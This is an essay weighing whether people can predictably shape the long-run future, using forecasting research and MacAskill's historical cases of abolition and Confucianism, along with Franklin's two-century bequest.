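# Can people predictably shape the long-run future? The objection from history and William MacAskill's examples

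## The objection from history and what a counterexample must show

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority today. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) contrast its concern for effects thousands or even millions of years away with familiar efforts on climate change or poverty, which look ahead by decades or perhaps a century. The philosopher William MacAskill brought the view to general readers in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). His case has three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better.

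The second premise supplies most of the argument's force. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, suppose a chance of just 0.1% that humanity survives for the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people living in each century. That gives an expected 100 trillion future people, more than 10,000 times the number alive today. If their joys and pains matter as much as ours, almost everything at stake lies far ahead. But the size of the future gives nobody a reason to do one thing rather than another unless they can tell which of their actions would make it better. So the third premise has to mean that we can *predictably* make future lives go better, and the track-record objection is aimed at exactly this point. Set out as premises, it runs:

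1. Influencing the long-run future can be a key moral priority only if people can predictably affect it.
2. Almost nobody in the past foresaw or steered the effects of their actions over more than a century.
3. If others have failed at something, we should expect to fail at it too, unless something relevant is different now.
4. Nothing relevant is different now.
5. So we should not expect to affect the long-run future predictably, and influencing it is not a key moral priority.

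Premise 2 is close to the "pessimistic induction" from our unimpressive record that the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2019) described in *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, a talk to an effective altruism conference. Premise 3 comes from *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review of MacAskill's book. In it, the philosopher Plant (2023) wrote that we should doubt our chances if others have failed, "unless we can identify what is different now". The obvious replies for a longtermist are to produce past successes or to name the difference. MacAskill tries both, giving historical cases such as the abolition of slavery and claiming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes the present unusual. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Plant finds the history unconvincing and thinks the appeal to AGI sounds "worryingly like special pleading".

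Another reply doesn't depend on history. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley accept that the long-run value of many actions is hard to predict, but not that this is true of all actions. They picture a golf ball that rolls unpredictably around a windy green until it drops into a hole and stays there. Human extinction is such a hole, so making it less likely has a predictable effect, even if we can foresee nothing else about the year 3000. In their example, a $20 billion asteroid deflection system halves a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century. With 100 trillion expected future people, that reduction saves 50 million lives in expectation, at a cost of $400 each.

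This weakens premise 3, since a known mechanism can be better evidence than a record of other people's failures. The physics of the asteroid is well understood, but the calculation also depends on a forecast of the billion years afterwards, which we don't understand well. If humanity were going to last only another thousand years anyway, the same system would save 50,000 expected lives at $400,000 each.

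### Tarsney's reasons for pessimism

Tarsney began by observing that it is hard to find anyone who accurately predicted something non-trivial more than a century ahead. Failed predictions are easier to find. In the 1890s the physicist Albert Michelson expected further progress in physics to come from measurements precise to the sixth decimal place. According to Tarsney, Karl Marx's theory of history proved wrong, and utopian planners expected new social systems that never took over.

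He did not want to read too much into the list, because it contains only a few cherry-picked data points, each open to dispute. He was not sure, for example, that Michelson's remark was as silly as it sounds. Forecasters also now have tools that nobody had one or two hundred years ago. Even so, there is next to no evidence of people making interesting and accurate predictions more than a century ahead. Premise 2 also requires that people have tried and failed. Tarsney suggested that researchers assemble a systematic dataset of long-range predictions and of explicit attempts to influence the far future.

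His next reason, which doesn't depend on the historical record, is that the further we look from our own surroundings, the more likely we are to lack some basic idea that would change our whole picture (an unknown unknown). Someone in 1800 who wanted to shape the distant future had to do so without evolutionary theory or the concept of computing. Plant reports that MacAskill grants something similar in his book, observing that a person born in 1500 who wanted to improve today's world would have had little idea what to do.

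In the last and most original of his three reasons, Tarsney suspects that the qualities effective altruists look for in a problem each make it harder to predict. Effective altruists try to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and they usually rank problems by how important, neglected and tractable they are. If a problem is tractable, human action can change it. If it is important, other people will probably try to change it, and if it has been neglected so far, nobody knows how they will go about it.

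The things we can predict over long periods tend to lack at least one of the three. In a million years our local supercluster will still contain more than a million galaxies, but nobody can do anything about that. Humanity will not die out from everyone forgetting to drink water for a week, but that problem is not neglected. Initials carved deep into a rock in an empty field may well be legible in a thousand years, because no one will care enough to remove them.

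Tarsney offered this as an untested idea he had been considering for a couple of months. Extinction looks like a partial exception. It would matter enormously and still persist, because nobody would be left to reverse it. Tarsney says existential risk is the area where persistence seems easiest to find, and that proponents of other interventions have to show that theirs would last too. By contrast with extinction, every later generation can interfere with changes to values or institutions.

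### Predicting the future and predicting a difference

A questioner at the talk asked whether forecasting the future is the same as forecasting the effect of our actions on it. Tarsney thought not. We can predict what galaxies will do but can't influence them, so being able to predict something doesn't mean we can control it. Predicting the effect of an act also requires comparing the future with the act to the future without it, and only one of those ever happens. Historians can check how the world went after a reform, but they can't rerun the century without it or run a randomised trial on the course of civilisation. Tarsney's host mentioned that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasting for decades, had resorted to testing counterfactual forecasts in the video game *Civilization*, where researchers can replay history.

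People may also be able to foresee an action's effect without being able to forecast the future in general. Someone who builds an asteroid defence may have no idea what the world of 2500 will look like, yet know that the defence makes it more likely that humanity will survive until then. So a general forecasting record, whether good or poor, can't prove whether people can foresee the effects of particular actions. It is indirect evidence, though much better than anecdotes about Michelson.

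### The evidence on long-range forecasting

Most discussions start from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which scored experts' forecasts of political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead. Tarsney repeated the popular summary that experts often do little better than dart-throwing chimps, a reading Tetlock has since rejected. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports that specialists in the 2005 study struggled to beat either experts from other fields or simple extrapolation from base rates, but that the study did not show that they were no better than chance. The 2005 study also had no data bearing directly on forecasts beyond five years.

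Older forecasts do little to fill that gap. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts of ten years or more that could now be graded, and found very little. Some forecasts were precise enough, such as one from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Many were too vague, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which nobody can grade without deciding what counts as reliable. Forecasters rarely attached probabilities, had weak incentives to be accurate, and left no baseline for judging how hard their questions were. Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but found its results hard to learn from as well.

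The best data he had were short-range. In Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance about 375 days before a question closed. Its top performers, the "superforecasters", did substantially better than chance that far ahead, and about as well as they did at 125 days. This fits a slow decline in accuracy, but over a period far shorter than a century.

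Since then, some 25-year forecasts have reached their end dates. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. He and his co-authors scored the answers in 2022. They chose slow-moving variables to give forecasters "a sporting chance". Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster over longer horizons on topics where expertise had given no advantage in short-range forecasts. Tetlock and his colleagues acknowledge that they had small samples, a crude measure of expertise and a flawed probability scale, and that forecasters had little time to deliberate. The scores also depend on how history happened to turn out. The specialists' advantage grew when the researchers rescored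 the answers as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, but disappeared when they supposed a nuclear war instead.

Economic forecasts give a similar picture, but they start to fail at horizons that are short by longtermist standards. In *An empirical evaluation of some long-horizon macroeconomic forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2026) ran simple statistical models on 136 historical series, each covering roughly 150 years. Outcomes fell inside the models' predicted ranges about as often as they should at 10 and 25 years, so the models were reasonably well calibrated at those horizons, but they were not at 50 years. Morikawa (2022) found that economists' own forecasts of growth and inflation were too high even at ten years, and that among academics, specialists in macroeconomics and growth were less accurate than the rest.

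None of this measures how well people predict the *difference* that an act makes. David Rhys Bernard, who wrote the chapter on the prospects of forecasting the far future in *Essays on Longtermism* with Eva Vivalt, came closer in an analysis for the research group Rethink Priorities. He took eight randomised trials of development programmes, including cash transfers in Mexico and deworming in Kenya, with follow-ups of 5 to 20 years. He used separate data to fit a statistical model of how early outcomes relate to late ones, then applied it to each trial's early results to predict the later gap between people who had received the programme and people who had not. The trials had measured that gap, so Bernard could see how far off each prediction was. He could also compare early and late predictions of the same result, so the trend wasn't distorted by some results being harder to predict than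 others.

The squared error rose by only 0.0009 a year (in units based on the spread of outcomes in the control group), with a 95% interval from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are compatible with no decline at all. Bernard then asked how much a careful reasoner should trust a forecast *t* years out. Such a reasoner starts from the expectation that a programme does nothing and moves towards the forecast only as far as its noise allows:

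weight on the forecast = 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.0009 × *t*)

Here 0.054 is the variance of the programmes' true effects. The weight starts at 100%, and Bernard calculates that it falls to 10% after 561 years and 1% after 6,168 years. The rounded figures above give slightly shorter times.

Suppose a naive estimate credits a programme with one unit of benefit every year for a million years. Adding up the formula's weights gives an expected benefit of about 580 units, of which about 59 fall in the first hundred years. Most of the value still lies beyond the first century, as longtermists would say, but the total is about 1,700 times smaller than the naive estimate.

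These numbers depend heavily on their assumptions. Bernard calls it "heroic" to assume that a trend seen over 20 years continues indefinitely, and when he let the noise grow faster or slower than linearly, the time to reach 10% ranged from 68 years to 13,276. Trials with long follow-ups may also be unusually predictable. And the formula describes how confidence in a forecast fades, which is different from washing out, where the effects themselves fade. An action can change the world for ten thousand years even if nobody could have known that it would.

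Better evidence will be slow to arrive. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the results of a large tournament, it said it would compare the participants' accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050. For now, the evidence supports some skill in forecasting slow-moving questions 25 years ahead, and there is almost no evidence about forecasts beyond 50 years. This leaves the strong form of premise 2 unproven but also gives longtermists little support, which is why so much of the dispute is about particular historical cases.

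### Significance, persistence, contingency and foresight

To judge such cases, MacAskill's book gives a formula that, as Plant describes it, multiplies three factors. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts once brought about. Contingency is how much it depended on particular actions, rather than coming about anyway sooner or later.

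Suppose a reformer persuades a country to adopt a law that adds 10 units of value a year and stays in force for 1,000 years. Without the reformer, somebody else would have got the same law passed 50 years later. The law's significance is 10 and its persistence is 1,000, but its contingency is only 0.05, because the reformer made a difference for 50 of the 1,000 years. The product is 10 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 500 units. If nobody else would ever have passed the law, contingency would be 1 and the product 10,000. Because the factors multiply, a law that lasts 1,000 years can still be a modest achievement for the person who brought it in. Contingency is also the hardest of the three to establish, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise.

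An action can score high on all three without answering the track-record objection, because the formula measures the action's effects, not whether anyone expected them. In one of MacAskill's examples, early humans spread across the globe and hunted many of the largest animals to extinction. The loss is permanent, it was surely significant, and it may well have been contingent on the hunting. But no hunter had any reason to think about the animals of the distant future. The example shows that people can change the long-run future, which few critics deny, but it does not support the claim that they can do so on purpose.

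A counterexample must therefore meet a fourth condition, foresight: the actor must have had good reason, at the time, to expect the long-run effect that followed. Hope is not enough, since many founders have hoped that their teaching would last for ever, and a few were bound to be right. Nor is it enough to have foreseen a nearer effect, such as the end of a particular trade or the victory of a particular party, if the lasting effect was unplanned. To answer the objection, a single action has to meet all four conditions. Tarsney's carved initials meet every condition except significance, and the animal extinctions meet every condition except foresight.

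How long the effect must last depends on which longtermist is arguing. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley accept a long-term future that starts a hundred years from now, so an effect foreseen two centuries ahead would count for them. MacAskill subtitled his book *A Million-Year View*, and Plant judges him by that timescale. Plant writes that bringing about a great reform 300 years sooner would be a magnificent achievement, but "disappointingly short-term" as proof that we can shape the world a million years from now.

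## MacAskill's two cases in 2022: the abolition of slavery and the spread of Confucianism

MacAskill uses abolition and Confucianism to support the claim that people can change values in lasting ways, and does not present either case as a feat of prediction. Early in *What We Owe the Future* he concedes that "there are not many examples of people deliberately aiming at long-run impacts", though he thinks that a few, such as the Greek historian Thucydides, tried and succeeded. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that people can improve the long-term future either by making sure that humanity survives or by improving the values that guide later societies. The second route is the one that needs support from history, since later generations can revise values but can't reverse extinction. MacAskill also looked for inferior technical standards that had stuck, as people often say of the QWERTY keyboard,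 and found "approximately zero" plausible examples.

MacAskill has to show that a society's values could easily have been different, and that values can last a very long time once they take hold. His main evidence for the first claim is abolition, and for the second, the spread of Confucianism. He makes the first claim cautiously, saying in remarks quoted in *Reclaiming Moral Capital*, an essay on his book, that abolition "at least arguably, was significantly contingent".

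### How Britain turned against slavery

MacAskill's hero is Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker with dwarfism who had seen slavery in Barbados and set out to turn his fellow Quakers against it. The historian Wyman-McCarthy, in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, describes Lay's methods as close to guerrilla theatre, and most people who knew Lay found him exasperating.

Christopher Leslie Brown, the historian whose *Moral Capital* (2006) is MacAskill's main source, explained to 80,000 Hours in 2022 why the Quakers eventually listened to the opponents of slavery among them. Many Quakers owned slaves, but they condemned violence and had no priesthood that could silence dissenters. In Pennsylvania and the colonies around it, enslaved people usually made up 5 or 10% of the population, so Quakers there could question slavery without threatening the whole social order. In Barbados, where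 everything depended on sugar plantations, Quaker dissent never got far.

By the 1770s the Quakers were expelling members who kept slaves. At first they were deciding what it meant to be a Quaker, not trying to reform anyone else. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker pamphleteer in Philadelphia, took the case against slavery to people outside the group. American colonists had begun to invoke natural rights in their quarrel with Parliament, and Benezet asked about the natural rights of the enslaved. British writers mocked slaveholders who talked of liberty, and Americans replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side was proposing to free anyone, but in Brown's view the quarrel led people to see slavery as something for which someone was to blame, rather than as a fact of life, so opposing it could be a sign of virtue.

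In 1787 a small group in London, including Quakers and the young Thomas Clarkson, founded a society to abolish the British slave trade. Within a few years their supporters were sending Parliament hundreds of petitions and boycotting slave-grown sugar. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution then stalled the campaign. It recovered partly by luck. After the prime minister, William Pitt, died in 1806, several long-standing opponents of the trade came into office for reasons that had nothing to do with slavery. Their ministry lasted about a year, long enough for Parliament to ban the trade in 1807. Another political change helped in 1832, when the Reform Act widened the vote and weakened the slaveholders' allies in Parliament. In 1833 the new Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire and paid the slaveholders for their losses.

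Britain then used its navy and diplomats against other countries' slave trades, and this pressure explains much of how abolition spread. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, goes further and says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. That is too strong, because enslaved rebels in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose in 1791 and had won their freedom and an independent state, Haiti, by 1804, before Britain had banned even the trade. Still, Britain's influence extends MacAskill's argument beyond Britain. If the world's rejection of slavery depended on Britain, and Britain's on a campaign that might never have started, then a few activists may have changed the values of the whole world.

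### Would slavery have ended anyway?

The best-known argument that abolition would have happened anyway comes from the historian Eric Williams. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining ground. Wyman-McCarthy reports that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits by showing that the Atlantic slave economy stayed lucrative well into the nineteenth century. The claim about free-market ideas has held up better. Brown adds that the movement against the slave trade arose when the trade was at its height, and that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable.

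*What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, accuses MacAskill of dismissing Williams out of hand. It also objects that he cites the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn describes his own findings as consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. The first criticism is fair, but the second may not matter much. Williams also argued that profits from slavery helped to pay for the Industrial Revolution, and the Blackburn book is about how Europeans built slavery in the Americas, not how it ended. Someone could accept Williams's claim about profits and reject his explanation of abolition. Brown thinks the links between industrialisation and abolition need another generation of research.

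The more serious rival explanation, which MacAskill attributes to the historian David Eltis, is that a general movement towards liberalism in north-western Europe made abolition very likely. On this view, once people believed in equal rights, they would feel pressure to oppose slavery for the sake of consistency. MacAskill replies that societies tolerate moral inconsistency for very long periods. People today are outraged by cruelty to a dog, for example, while billions of farm animals suffer and die every year. Brown makes the same point by noting that lawyers had called slavery contrary to nature since Roman times, yet no abolition movement followed for centuries.

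This shows that liberal ideas were not enough by themselves, though they may still have made a substantial difference. Brown has moved somewhat towards Eltis's view. He told *Asterisk* that he is now less sceptical about the influence of Enlightenment and evangelical thought than when he wrote his book.

Brown's statements about contingency have also varied. In his book, he calls the British movement "a historical accident" that "just as easily might never have occurred", a passage MacAskill quotes. In the *Asterisk* interview, he denies that abolition in the Americas, or today's consensus against slavery, was inevitable, but adds, "I'm not saying that it was unlikely or highly contingent". He told 80,000 Hours, however, that the changes of the nineteenth century were "actually very unlikely".

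Part of the difference comes from what Brown was asked about. He thinks the least likely step was the start of an organised movement, and that once one existed and every generation had to argue about slavery, some legislation against it became far more likely. He also doubts that anyone could have taken slavery off the political agenda after the American Revolution. Even so, the two interviews are not entirely consistent, and Brown readily acknowledges that nobody can know how things would have gone otherwise.

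Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown stresses the contingency of the moment, while MacAskill stresses the activists' choices. This is a further problem for MacAskill, because an event can be contingent without being anyone's achievement. If abolition needed the American Revolution, it depended on a war that no abolitionist started or controlled. Brown does think individuals mattered, Clarkson above all, but he also thinks Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one, if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six. He suggests that evangelicals might have provided another route without the Quakers, because planters kept them from preaching to the enslaved. These alternatives make Lay look less essential.

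### Three hundred years out of a million

Plant finds it hard to believe that abolition would never have happened. He observes that in other rights movements, many people had the same ideas at around the same time. If Peter Singer had not written *Animal Liberation* in 1975, Plant argues, somebody else would surely have made the case. That suggests to him a contingency "on the order of decades". He says he is no historian, and he supposes 300 years only to be generous.

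Brown's work gives some reason to distrust the comparison. He argues that the women's rights movement came directly out of the campaign against slavery, and that later movements made one another more likely in the same way. If so, these movements are not independent evidence of what would have happened without abolitionism.

Suppose, though, that Plant's 300 years is right and abolition lasts a million years. The abolitionists then made a difference for 0.03% of that time. In MacAskill's formula, the value of what they did is significance × 1,000,000 × 0.0003, or 300 years of a world without slavery. If abolition lasts only 10,000 years, contingency rises to 0.03 and the answer is still 300. So when an act only brings forward something that was coming anyway, its value doesn't depend on how long the result lasts.

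The expected gain from abolition is much larger if there was even a small chance that slavery would never have ended. If that chance was 1%, and abolition would otherwise have come 300 years later, the expected gain over a million years is about 10,300 fewer years of slavery, almost all of it from the 1%. This is why MacAskill doesn't need abolition to have been unlikely. But it's hard to see what evidence could support 1% rather than 0.001%, which would reduce the expected gain to 310 years. The historical argument doesn't support anything close to a million years of slavery. Brown says that slavery could have lasted "well into the 20th century", and that it would have stayed useful to slaveholders in an industrial or service economy. For it to last a million years, something would also have to stop every later generation from abolishing it, and MacAskill suggests that value lock-in through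 AI could do this.

### Revolts, wars and politicians

The philosopher Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill dwells on Lay but does not mention Abraham Lincoln or the leaders of the Haitian Revolution, Toussaint Louverture and Jean-Jacques Dessalines. Schliesser could not recall any mention of the American Civil War either. He complains that in MacAskill's telling, moral change ended slavery, "not revolution, war, or the buying off of slaveowners". Schmon likewise writes in *Abolition* that slave uprisings and humanitarian campaigns together began the end of slavery in the West.

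MacAskill says that a full account of abolition would need its own book and would cover the resistance of enslaved people. He focuses on the parts of the story that are unexpected or hard to explain because he wants to know whether abolition was contingent. Enslaved people have resisted throughout history, for obvious reasons. It is harder to explain why people who benefited from slavery attacked it, and why they did so in Britain at that time and in no earlier slave society. MacAskill also says in the book that politicians and enslaved rebels helped to end slavery.

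That is a good reason to study the Quakers when asking why the British movement began, but studying them is a poor way to find out how contingent the end of slavery was. Looking only at the surprising steps makes the whole process seem surprising, when constant resistance made slavery costly and dangerous to maintain regardless of Quaker objections. Haiti shows that slavery could end in at least one other way, though Brown regards the conditions there as very unusual. Where a war or a change of ministry decided the matter, the result depended on people who often had other aims.

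### What the abolitionists expected

The abolitionists set out to end the British slave trade and did, but they were much less successful at predicting what would follow. Brown told *Asterisk* that they expected slavery to decline steadily once the trade stopped. When it didn't, campaigners suspected that planters were smuggling people in and proposed a register of the enslaved population. Then they tried to make slavery milder, but the planters refused to cooperate. After that, they pressed for gradual emancipation and finally for immediate emancipation. So a well-informed group, working full-time on one question, misjudged the main effect of its own reform over about 25 years.

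The abolitionists had even less reason to be confident about their effects over centuries. Slavery had all but disappeared from England and France by the end of the twelfth century, and both countries later became slave traders on a massive scale. An abolitionist who knew this could hope that a new ban would hold, but not count on it. Their campaign also had some longer-run effects that few of them would have wanted. Brown notes that Europeans later used the fight against slavery as an excuse for colonising Africa.

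*What We Owe the Past* draws on Lay's biographer, Marcus Rediker, to show that Lay wanted abolition as part of a larger revolution against the values of the marketplace. Slavery was abolished decades after his death, but the revolution he hoped for did not happen.

This makes the abolitionists poor evidence that people can choose an action *for* its effects centuries later. The suffering of millions of people at the time was still enough to justify their campaign.

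### The spread of Confucianism

With Confucianism the timescale is longer. Confucius (551–479 BC) taught while rival Chinese states were fighting one another and their rulers were looking for advisers. The debates of this period, which ran until 221 BC, are known as the Hundred Schools of Thought. MacAskill describes four of the schools:

- Confucians sought self-improvement through ritual and taught respect for parents and rulers. Under Confucian legal principles, a son who beat his father committed a serious crime, but a father who beat his son did not.
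- Legalists thought people naturally wicked, and relied on harsh punishment, a rich government and a strong army.
- Mohists condemned luxury and nepotism, and some of them formed armed groups to defend weaker cities.
- Daoists thought it foolish to control the world through rigid norms, and preferred spontaneous, noncoercive action.

Legalism prevailed first, when the state of Qin, which had governed on Legalist lines for over a century, conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BC and founded the first Chinese empire. In 213 BC its court ordered the burning of privately held copies of the Confucian classics and other schools' writings. But the dynasty collapsed within a few years, and the Han dynasty replaced it. In 136 BC the Han emperor Wu reserved the court's official teaching posts for experts in five Confucian classics, and in 124 BC he founded an academy to train future officials in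 them. MacAskill compares Chinese thought to molten glass that "had cooled and set" by the Song dynasty (960–1279). He adds that people in countries with a Confucian heritage still have distinctively Confucian views about what matters in life and how children should behave.

The persistence of Confucianism is impressive, but it's less clear which of its ideas persisted. Confucius left no book, and his followers compiled the *Analects*, the best-known record of his sayings. Han scholars combined his teaching with theories of yin and yang and the reading of omens. More than a thousand years later, Zhu Xi (1130–1200) reworked it again, partly in answer to Buddhism. Zhu's commentaries were the standard for the civil service examinations from the early fourteenth century until 1905. Respect for parents and for learning goes back to Confucius, but much of the doctrine that candidates memorised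 came later.

None of these people could have foreseen the outcome. Confucius spent years looking for a ruler who would put his ideas into practice and died without finding one. He said he was passing on the wisdom of the past, not creating anything new. Emperor Wu wanted capable and loyal officials for his own government. When Zhu Xi died, the Song court had banned his teaching as false learning, so nobody had much reason to expect it to dominate the examinations for almost six centuries.

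In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) points out that the age of the Hundred Schools is also called the Warring States period. He thinks the absence of an empire helped so many schools flourish, and notes that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting values are, by MacAskill's own account, results of conquest. On this view, an army rather than the philosophers ended the debate, and an emperor later chose Confucianism.

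Conquest can't be the whole explanation, since Qin conquered all its rivals and its official creed, Legalism, fell with it about fifteen years later. Unlike Legalism, Confucianism had a secure place in the training of officials under successive dynasties. This supports Schliesser's other complaint, that MacAskill pays too little attention to institutions. It also makes it harder to judge how contingent Confucianism's success was. If the Qin dynasty had lasted, Confucius might now be as obscure as the Mohists. But any large empire needs educated and obedient officials, so its rulers might eventually have adopted some other doctrine that taught learning and obedience. The name and texts of Confucianism were therefore probably more contingent than its values.

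### Scoring the two cases

| Condition | Abolition | Confucianism |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | Very high, and clearly good | High, but people disagree about whether it was good |
| Persistence | About two centuries so far | About two thousand years, with large changes to the doctrine |
| Contingency | Plausibly high for the start of the British movement; unknown for the end of slavery worldwide | Plausibly high for the texts and the founder's fame; doubtful for the values |
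| Foresight | Partial: campaigners achieved their immediate aim but misjudged what would follow, and had little basis for a forecast of centuries | None that the record shows, for Confucius, the Han court or Zhu Xi |

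## Selection bias and hindsight: counting failures as well as successes

MacAskill chose abolition and Confucianism from among the efforts that lasted, so these examples don't show how often such efforts last. The journalist Kelsey Piper made this point in her 2022 review of *What We Owe the Future* in *Asterisk*. She thinks the book sometimes offers only an "existence proof" that people can change the values of later centuries, because some have. Anyone deciding what to do today also needs to know what share of the people who tried to affect the long-term future succeeded, and how many founded institutions that outlived them but developed values unlike their own.

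Piper shares most of the longtermist worldview and thinks people can affect the far future, chiefly by preventing extinction. She doubts other ways of affecting it because of the record of ordinary charity. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has spent more than a decade estimating the cost-effectiveness of giving children deworming pills, and its error bars have narrowed only a little, even though researchers can run trials of the pills.

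### Survivors, luck and drift

The simplest mistake is to study only the survivors. Suppose that 1,000 people each found a school of thought and ten of the schools last a thousand years. A historian of those ten might notice that they all had devoted followers, but couldn't tell whether devotion helped without also studying the other 990. The Mohist school, for example, died out even though its members were devoted enough to defend other people's cities.

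People also mistake luck for foresight. The ten founders whose schools survived may seem to have foreseen it, even if all 1,000 made the same prediction. Hindsight bias adds to this, because once we know an outcome, we notice the signs that pointed to it and forget the ones that pointed elsewhere.

Finally, a lasting effect may not be one that anybody wanted. An institution can survive for centuries while its managers turn it to other purposes. Even if the new purposes are better, the founder has not shaped the future as intended.

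A complete list of attempts would correct only the first of these errors. To separate foresight from luck, a researcher also needs to know what each founder predicted beforehand and why. Detecting drift requires knowing what each founder was trying to achieve.

### Four kinds of attempt

*The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad*, a September 2022 essay on the blog Cold Button Issues, made a rough start on such a list. The pseudonymous blogger accepts that future people matter, but argues that past attempts to act on their behalf are easy to find and successful ones are not.

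Benjamin Franklin is the best documented case, because he wrote down a forecast. In June 1789 he added a codicil to his will leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, which the cities were to lend to young married craftsmen. Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* quotes Franklin's calculations for Boston. After a hundred years the fund would hold £131,000, and its managers would spend £100,000 on public works. The remaining £31,000 would grow to £4,061,000 over the next hundred years. Both figures imply growth of 5% a year. Franklin divided the final sum between the town and the state, "not presuming to carry my views farther".

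The money did arrive, but the two trusts together held $6.5 million in 1991, against the $36 million Franklin had forecast, and the managers in both cities had failed to keep lending to craftsmen (Yenawine, 1995, *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*). Boston used its first payout to build a technical school, which opened in 1908. When the second payout fell due in 1990, both cities planned to spend it on training young people for trades (Woltman, 1990, *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities*). But $850,000 of Philadelphia's money went to the science museum named after Franklin, which put it towards a building campaign that produced an IMAX theatre, among other things (The Franklin Institute, *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story*).

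Franklin's foresight was better than the blogger allows. He named a sum and a date two centuries ahead, had good reason to expect growth from compound interest, and came within a factor of six. Much of the money also went to the kind of people he had in mind, though not in the form he specified. The blogger objects that the bequest was insignificant, "basically a rounding error" beside everything else Franklin did, and that he might have done more good by throwing another party as ambassador to France. But Franklin had come home from France four years before he wrote the codicil, and he died ten months after it. A gift of £2,000 that pays for a modest amount of education is a small success. A fair test would compare it with what the same £2,000 could have done in 1790.

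Perpetual foundations work on a similar principle. They spend so little each year that their capital never shrinks, which treats people in every future year as equally deserving. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations helped to pay for the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops in poor countries, but both were fairly young at the time. The blogger also uses the Ford Foundation as an example of drift, because within a few decades it had moved so far left that members of the Ford family distanced themselves from it. The blogger adds that people with malaria can complain about a malaria charity that achieves nothing, but the people a long-term charity fails can't complain because they have not been born.

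Communist revolutionaries accepted enormous suffering, for themselves and others, to create a classless society. The blogger considers the result a total failure that plausibly killed nearly 100 million people. The warning for longtermists is that when a plan causes immediate and extreme harm, its forecast of distant benefits has to be very accurate for the plan to do more good than harm.

The blogger judges religions differently, because several have shifted the values of billions of people over centuries or millennia, and believers who hoped to save immortal souls were thinking about longer periods than any secular longtermist. The blogger then sets religions aside and concludes that "the dismal record of (secular) longtermism speaks for itself". But leaving out the category with the most lasting effects is also a form of selection. A better reason to discount religions is that their founders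 often did not expect the effects they had. One reader of the essay suggested Saint Paul, who helped to build an institution that has lasted two thousand years, as an example of a religious leader who thought long-term. Yet Paul's letters suggest that he thought the world had little time left, because he expected Christ to return within the lifetime of people he knew.

### The counterexamples and the reference class

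Another reader answered with three successes, including the US Constitution, whose stated aims include securing liberty for "our posterity" and which is still in force. Piper also calls the founding of the United States one of the biggest longtermist successes in history, but she asks how many governments founded with similar hopes failed, in France alone over the same period. France adopted four constitutions between 1791 and 1799. She also wonders how good the US founders would think the country is today, and what their example offers to anyone who isn't in a position to start a revolution.

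The next example was Abraham Lincoln, who supposedly urged Congress to abolish slavery by constitutional amendment because this would settle the fate of "unborn millions to come". The reader was right to be unsure how reliable the quotation was, since it comes from a congressman's recollection published some twenty years after the event. By then the congressman knew the outcome and could have credited Lincoln with foresight he hadn't shown. Still, the amendment itself is evidence of foresight, because its supporters knew that repealing it would take two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. They therefore had good reason to expect it to last as long as the Constitution did.

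The last was John F. Kennedy, who spoke of "peace for all time" in 1963 as he sought to limit nuclear testing. Nuclear tests have since become rare, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people once feared, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. It is hard to tell how much of this Kennedy and his successors achieved. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, whatever anyone did, there would still have been a 44% chance of going 81 years without one.

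Failed utopias are much easier to find in the historical record than successful attempts to prevent a disaster, and this biases the count against longtermists. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad is sceptical of most claims that long-term effects should decide what we do, but he allows that the Space Guard Survey may be an exception. For $70 million, this US programme has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. If it one day helps to prevent an impact, people may know that it did. But most work of this kind only makes a disaster less likely when it probably would not have happened anyway, which leaves nothing for a historian to count.

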